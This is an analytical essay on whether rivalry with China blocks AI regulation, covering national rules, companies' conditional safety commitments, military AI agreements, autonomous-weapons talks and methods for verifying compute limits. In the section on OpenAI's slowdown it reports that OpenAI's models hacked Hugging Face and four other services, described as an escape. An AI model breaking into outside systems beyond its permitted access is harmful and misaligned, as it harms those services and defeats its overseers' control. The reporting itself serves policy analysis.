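The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds, and CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The argument that countries that regulate AI will lose to their rivals should have kept legislators from proposing such a rule, but they proposed it anyway, and one of the sponsors is a Republican. However, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and Congress doesn't have to pass the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Fear of falling behind China may not explain the delay, since Congress is also slow on many subjects unrelated to China.

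### What China's rules cover

China already had binding rules on AI in January 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies and that Biden had not asked whether China would do the same. Sacks's own answer was "Obviously not." Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies serving the Chinese public to file their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". They also require regulators to give equal weight to development and security. Xi Jinping has likewise urged officials to master the core technologies of AI while warning of "unprecedented risks".

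The rules delayed some companies. Baidu waited about six months for the assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. After regulators standardised the paperwork, most leading models passed within weeks, Abiri writes, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

None of this does much to restrain frontier development. The measures apply to services offered to the public, so a laboratory can train a stronger model and use it internally without complying with them. The assessments also mostly cover content, so they reveal little about dangerous capabilities. Sacks was wrong that China would not regulate, but China's rules were not a substitute for the safety reports that Biden had wanted from frontier developers.

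Rivalry may have softened the Chinese rules. The final version dropped an earlier draft's demands that every provider get a licence in advance and guarantee that its model's output was accurate. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But there are other possible explanations, since no developer could have met the accuracy rule and the government wanted economic growth whatever the Americans were doing. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from speeches and successive drafts, because it does not publish its deliberations.

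The rules that survived are better evidence of Chinese priorities. The government held back a leading Chinese chatbot for months over its political content, after ChatGPT had become famous worldwide. Fear of falling behind did not outweigh a risk the Party took seriously. If Chinese leaders came to worry as much about losing control of AI, they might well accept delays over that too.

### Promises with an escape clause

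Some companies have written the fear of falling behind into their safety policies. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures, because if a careful developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this situation has not yet arisen.

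The industry list is stricter than Anthropic's own. The industry list, for example, calls for safeguards and security that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat on models that could replace the few experts able to develop new kinds of biological weapon. For the same models, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the threat. It also promises to follow the industry list where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

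Under the policy, rivalry affects the cost of safety as well as the willingness to pay for it, because the security a laboratory needs depends on which attackers are outside a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not need to guard against theft by each other. A laboratory that expects a hostile state to steal its models has to pay for much stronger defences.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards stricter than its rival's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to include new protections during training.

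Conditional promises can help in a stag hunt, but they do little when there are many developers and any careless one can release all the others from their promises. Dozens of companies are building large models in China alone, so at least one developer will probably always be careless.

Chinese developers have made commitments too. In Seoul in 2024, Zhipu AI and the other signatories agreed to set limits on risk and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised safety teams, adversarial testing and more transparency. These measures are useful, but the commitments include no conditions under which a company must stop.

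### When OpenAI slowed down

Fear of falling behind did not stop OpenAI from pausing some of its training in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July. Afterwards, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that tightening security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

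The timing makes this a useful test. Kimi K3 had come out the same month, and OpenAI slowed down anyway.

OpenAI did not slow down for long. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, although early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking had been one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI may also have had motives other than safety for slowing down, since a second escape could have ruined the company and computing power was short. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save capacity. At a recent staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

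### Slowing down together

A coordinated slowdown would address the fear of falling behind, at least among those who took part. In July 2026, AI researchers, some of them at OpenAI, signed a letter asking for tools to "pace" development. They were mainly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can follow. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause yet but wanted to be able to pause later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries, has also called for coordination on pacing.

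OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026) read this as a fancy way of saying that there would be no limits. That seems a little harsh, since even conditional limits would be stricter than anything the companies have agreed to so far.

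The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, and the figure falls as laboratories train larger models or use their compute more efficiently. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November. He admitted that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

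Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw drawbacks in perplexity. It describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory that had reached its perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan expects the limit to push laboratories to do so. He also thinks the measure is easy to game.

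A further difficulty is that if only American companies kept to a limit, a Chinese laboratory might be the first to pass it.

American companies may not be free to agree on restraint among themselves. Antitrust law exists to stop deals such as carmakers agreeing to sell no better cars for a year, which would save them money at their customers' expense. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts on the question, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from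 regulators.

This legal obstacle would exist even if China had no AI industry. Companies can reduce the legal risk by each adopting a limit separately, as Pachocki suggested, but each would remain free to drop its limit. A government limit, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, would remove most of the legal risk and also bind companies that would not adopt one voluntarily.

### Was China the reason?

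People who oppose a rule can always mention China, so doing so is poor evidence of why they oppose it. Sacks used the success of DeepSeek's R1 model to defend Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump had signed the repeal a week earlier, on the day R1 came out. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in July 2024, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and its pledge on AI did not mention China.

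Private records would be better evidence if they showed officials or executives worrying about a rival before they had anyone to persuade. It would also help to know whether the same people accept similar rules when no foreign rival is involved. Some of them have a poor record of doing so. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to Abiri. OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS, but by March 2025 it was telling the White House that US state rules could undermine national security. DeepSeek's rise might explain the change, as might the arrival of a president who disliked AI regulation.

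A company's lobbying can also contradict its public statements. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores complained that while Altman was discussing a pause in September 2026, OpenAI was trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required. An audit in Massachusetts would help China very little, so cost and legal liability are more likely reasons for opposing one than fear of falling behind China.

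Another test is whether decisions change in response to news about the rival. In 2026, news about American models seems to have mattered more than news about Chinese ones. The White House became more cautious after Mythos, and OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Neither reversed course when the Chinese model Kimi K3 was released. American voters may be adding to the pressure for caution, since a poll for Transformer found that they want the next president to back a slowdown.

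Anthropic's abandoned promise is the best evidence that competition changed a decision. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so China's role is unclear. It would be clearer if OpenAI and Google adopted the stricter measures and Anthropic still declined to because a Chinese company had not.

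## Why is military AI hard to limit?

An army usually has more to lose by falling behind than a software company does. Even so, the only specific limits on AI use that American and Chinese leaders have agreed to are military. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

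### What the two understandings cover

The Lima understanding is narrow, but both governments recorded it in almost the same words in their accounts of the meeting. Both accounts added that the two countries should develop military AI carefully. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered the Lima understanding the only concrete one on AI between them.

The Shenzhen understanding seems to cover much more, but its only public record is what Bessent told CNBC. Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. Bessent also described it in several ways, as Reuters reported. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement. A naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles by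 itself would comply with the last version but not the first.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Control | Involvement |
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or perhaps only major ones |
| Written record | Both governments' accounts | None published |
| Left out | Early warning, advice to leaders, all conventional weapons | What counts as "major" and as "involved" |

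Requiring human involvement is a weak limit because a person can approve an AI system's choices with little review. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers who used an AI system called Lavender to help choose bombing targets in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each one. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that its analysts checked targets independently. If the report is right, a human was involved in every strike, but Lavender's output largely determined the targets. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would allow this practice.

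The wording accepted in Lima has a similar gap, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but none of the steps leading up to it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. "Informing" includes the satellites and software used to determine whether an attack is under way and alert a president. China declined to sign an international text containing this broader wording in September 2024, but accepted the narrower wording in Lima two months later.

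Suppose an AI warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, about 99 alarms in 100 will be false. A president who had heard only that the system was 99% reliable might believe that 99 in 100 were real. The president would still have full control of the decision, as the Lima statement requires.

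In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Petrov's job was to inform the people who decided whether to launch, and he had no say in that decision himself. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement would not stop a government from giving a job like Petrov's to a machine.

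### Signatures

The United States also tried to win wider support for rules on military AI. Its voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023, asks governments to review AI weapons for legality, test them properly, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version repeated the 2022 promise about nuclear weapons, but the State Department removed that promise before other countries joined in November.

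The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. These also produce voluntary texts:

| Date | Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | About 60 countries | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| 2023 | Political Declaration | 58 countries by late 2024 | Drafted | Did not join | Did not join |
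| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | About 60 countries | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | REAIM principles, A Coruña, Spain | 35 of the 85 countries present | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China signed the first and vaguest REAIM text and none since. The United States dropped out after its change of president, as it did from civilian agreements on AI safety. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. Delegates also told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. That hesitation, which has little to do with China, would help explain why support fell so far.

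### Votes at the United Nations

Each year since 2023, the UN General Assembly has considered a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first by 164 votes to 5, with Russia and India against and China abstaining, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The committee approved the second, which set up talks in New York open to every country, by 161 votes to 3, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

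In December 2025 the full UN General Assembly adopted the third resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6. The United States had voted for the first two but joined Russia in voting against this one. The change made almost no difference to the total, and 163 countries voted in favour in committee in October 2026.

A Mexican resolution in 2025 on AI in nuclear command systems warned that technical faults could lead to accidental use of the weapons, as NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported. The UN's First Committee adopted it by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China was not among the eight. Three of those four had already promised in 2022 to keep humans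 in control, so they can hardly have objected to the principle. More likely, they did not want the General Assembly supervising their nuclear forces.

### Geneva, November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. After more than ten years of discussion, they agreed in September 2026 on a text defining autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

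The review conference that opened on 16 November had to decide whether to start those talks. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a binding treaty within a year, and the chair proposed two years. Britain, Germany and France wanted to leave open whether the result would be binding. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

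Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over whether the European Union could speak, and delegates had to hold the whole week's meetings informally. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed how the central sentence then changed:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
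- At about two on Saturday morning, the text was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference therefore told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That seems right in that each keeps a veto, but the talks will be shorter than Washington had asked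 for.

### What Russia and China want

Russia argues that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and that any talks must weigh states' defence interests alongside humanitarian concerns. It also wants the subject kept in a forum that works by consensus. According to Løvold, the head of Russia's delegation reportedly said in Geneva that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations.

Russia would lose more from a ban on autonomous weapons than from a limit on frontier models. It is fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones, and it has no frontier AI laboratory. Guiding a drone to a target takes far less computing than a frontier model does, so Russia can compete in this part of military AI.

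Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, is also outside both US–China understandings. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged Russia and China to match the 2022 promise on nuclear weapons. China made a narrower promise that November, but Russia did not follow.

China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it teaches itself to do things its makers did not expect. Militaries would not want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban without giving anything up.

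The United States and Russia are rivals, but they resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons together. The dispute in Geneva was mainly between countries that expect to need these weapons and countries that expect to face them. Russia would have voted the same way even if the United States and China had ended their rivalry. Rivalry still matters, because each military power would accept a ban more readily if it believed the others would obey it.

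Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who thinks the most committed countries are increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW stays blocked. Jurist cites a campaigners' count of 98 countries that support or are open to negotiating a binding agreement. Groups of countries negotiated treaties outside the CCW on landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

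### Why AI weapons are harder to limit than missiles

Satellites cannot count autonomous drones the way American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War. A drone that waits for a person to approve each attack can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight. Even friendly countries would have this difficulty checking each other's drones.

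Militaries also gain from letting weapons fire without human approval, because people react slowly. If a ship's crew first sees a missile 25 kilometres away, and it travels at one kilometre a second, they have 25 seconds to stop it. An operator who takes ten seconds to approve a shot leaves the gun 15 seconds to make it. If five missiles arrive together, approving the shots one at a time would take 50 seconds, twice the time available. American warships have therefore carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980. A rule requiring human approval for every shot would make these guns too slow to stop several missiles at once.

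In Ukraine, jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which makes the drone useless unless it can finish the attack by itself. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, told Reuters that the press had reported early use of fully autonomous systems there, according to The Straits Times. People still fly most of the drones in current wars, so the number of drone casualties is a poor measure of how far autonomy has spread. But each side has a strong reason to remove the pilot, and neither is likely to give up a useful weapon during a war. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called drones the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation, which suggests that the United States doesn't want to give them up either.

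Much military AI software starts out as a civilian product. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. A treaty that covered only models built for war would miss such cases, but extending it to every model an army might adapt would also mean regulating models that businesses use for ordinary work.

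Companies can set limits on military use, but a government may not accept them. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Competition with China may have made the Pentagon less patient, though any military would dislike having a supplier restrict its operations.

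Of the obstacles to limiting military AI, secrecy is the one most due to rivalry. To prove that a person still checks every nuclear warning, a government might have to show how its warning system recognises an attack. An enemy who knew that could try to fool the system, or to attack without setting it off.

### Are cheap nuclear promises worth having?

Limits on AI in nuclear weapons look feasible because countries give up little by accepting them. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and each country is safer if it keeps humans in control, whatever its rival does. Neither has a reason to cheat, so such a promise can hold without inspectors.

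The CCW's one success of this sort came in 1995, when its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had come to depend on them. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban.

The objection is that the Lima promise means little because it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. A government that had secretly automated its nuclear forces would be just as willing to make it as one that had not, so the promise is not good evidence of how either country commands its weapons. It may still have some effect inside each government, since an officer who proposes automatic launch now has to argue against the president's published position.

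Xi's promise may also become harder to keep. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to automate retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter to send launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads and the United States about 3,700, so Chinese planners have more reason than American ones to worry about a first strike. Better American missile defences would worry them more and strengthen the case for automating retaliation.

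Extending the promise to early warning would do more to prevent an accident. Each government could say, for example, that no alarm will reach its president until two separate kinds of sensor agree and a trained officer has reviewed both. Making this rule public would reveal little about the software, but the review would use up some of the few minutes a president has to decide.

Specialists in nuclear command would have to work out the details, but there is no public sign that they take part in the US–China dialogue on AI. Asia Society considers the State Department's arms-control bureau the natural choice for this part of the work, but the Treasury leads the American side of the talks.

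## Could rivals check that an AI agreement was being kept?

Governments would be more tempted to break a limit on frontier AI development than a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because a country that kept training models in secret might take the lead. Before accepting such a limit, each government would want a way to verify that the other was keeping to it.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

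States seldom agree to arm less, even though the world's armed forces cost $2.7 trillion in 2016 alone. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections, which could remove this fear, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that would help an enemy. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

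Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 5 if its rival caught it and ended the deal. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught is at least two-thirds. If the rival's spies and satellites would catch 80% of violations, nobody needs inspectors. If they would catch only 30%, the deal requires inspectors. Inspectors who could enter any military base might catch 90%, but they would also learn how to destroy those bases, so even an honest state would turn them away. Visits to a single factory might be safe but catch only 50%. The two states can make a deal only if some level of access in between catches at least two-thirds of violations without revealing too much.

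Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. That service had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to worry. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A Chinese or American refusal to open a data centre would be similarly weak evidence of cheating.

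Inspections may also expose a weakness that the inspected party wants to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. An AI laboratory with fewer working chips than its rivals suppose, or poor protection against theft, would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, rivals would always reach a deal. This follows because arming is simply a cost in their model, so both sides gain by avoiding it. But AI development also earns money and produces useful things, so a government might refuse to limit it even if it could watch every chip in its rival's territory.

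### AI compared with other technologies

Almost every weapon has some civilian relative, but some are much easier to control than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the difference to two properties. One is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how much else inspectors would see. They compared 24 military technologies and found roughly this pattern:

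| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships, tanks and aircraft: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

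The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, which made them easy to recognise, and the superpowers agreed to limit them. With satellites, the two uses became harder to distinguish, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

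The same AI model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and both armies and businesses are putting AI into almost everything they do. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, where they expect attempts to limit it to fail. They suggest agreements on behaviour instead, like the promises on military AI, though a government can then respond only after the damage is done. Dasdan rates AI as less favourable to coordination than successful cases of arms control on most of eight dimensions.

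The conclusion about AI is a forecast, because AI was not one of the 24 technologies. It also applies better to software than to the hardware used to train it. Nuclear agreements track uranium and plutonium, which only a few kinds of plant can produce in quantity, rather than trying to control knowledge of physics. Frontier training similarly needs many specialised chips in a few large sites, so an agreement about those chips would be more like a nuclear agreement than one covering AI in general.

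The comparison with nuclear agreements is weakest on speed. An enrichment plant needs time to turn civilian fuel into material for a bomb, but a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within a day, with no change visible by satellite.

### Three precedents

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work. Its inspectors would be able to travel freely, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, which alone had the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and set up controls later. It also objected to the inspections and to losing its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan by ten votes to none,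 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Baruch Plan would have opened the Soviet Union, a closed country, to foreign inspectors. It would also have stopped the Soviet bomb programme while the Americans still had their bombs. China might have similar objections to an AI agreement if it had to reveal its data centres before the United States gave up anything.

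The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned the programme's size only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, arguing that they would endanger defence and business secrets without catching cheats.

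The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the encouraging case. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of them on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides later agreed that inspectors would watch a single production site, using a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had by then decided that their generals' objections to inspections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting the country.

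Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. The inspections succeeded because inspectors had to answer a narrow question about objects they could count. AI inspectors would need equally narrow questions, but counting models would be harder because they are much easier to copy than missiles.

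### What each method could detect

An AI inspectorate would have to establish that declared data centres were doing only what their owners said, and that nobody had a large undeclared one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sets of methods for doing both. Together with other recent work, they suggest the following:

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Readiness in 2026 |
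|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who bought how many chips | Smuggled chips and forged papers | Partly in use, with no international register |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | In use |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are present and running | Undeclared sites, and most of what the chips compute | Possible now |
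| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Chips in transit or in storage | Possible within about a year |
| Activity reports from chips or attached devices | How much computing took place, and perhaps its purpose | Tampering by a skilled government | Needs years of research |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and false declarations | Small, loyal teams | Ready, with uncertain results |

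New chips are the easiest to count, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Chips already sold are harder to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others but might still miss around a million.

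Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the site can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel. With 100 chips, it fits in a shipping container. In a test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

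Electricity records help identify data centres, which use a lot of power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published estimate of how often this method would raise a false alarm.

Inspectors can settle some of these doubts by visiting sites, but what they see can be staged. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the alleged deception, in which inspectors were shown dummy servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines work. They could also pick chips at random and give the owner a day or two to deliver them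 to a nearby office. If a tenth of the chips were missing, requesting 30 would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

A trusted server can also help to check where a chip is. It sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may have caused the delay. A cheat could try to take over the server or relay signals along unusually fast cables. Nvidia is developing software to check chips' locations. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

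Finding out what a chip is doing is much harder. One method uses the snapshots of a model that developers save during training. Inspectors would pick two consecutive snapshots, repeat the training between them on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the result matches the second snapshot. Power meters could then show whether the site was doing enough undeclared computing to train a second, secret model. But a developer might cheat by preparing data that passes the check, and researchers do not yet know how to rule this out.

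Other proposals would have the chip keep its own record. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist falsification by a government. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so an agreement that depended on them could be five and a half to eight years away. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature of the 20 in the survey.

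Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. If 300 people knew about a forbidden project and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would report it. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful in a country where the security services watch them all. Still, inspectors learned about much of Iraq's hidden weapons work only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and Vladimir Pasechnik's defection exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program.

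Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in these methods, and they found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But most of the devices do not exist yet, and they expect cheats to get around the chip-based methods until there is much more progress. A register of large data centres could start with the tools available now, but a cap on training would need more than those tools if either side was determined to cheat.

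### A training run of 10²⁷ operations

Some proposed treaties would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Two of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above 10²⁷ operations, about twice the estimated total used to train xAI's Grok 4.

Suppose a government wants to break that limit of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, using chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Each chip can do about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time, so the government would need about 290,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as some 330,000 American homes.

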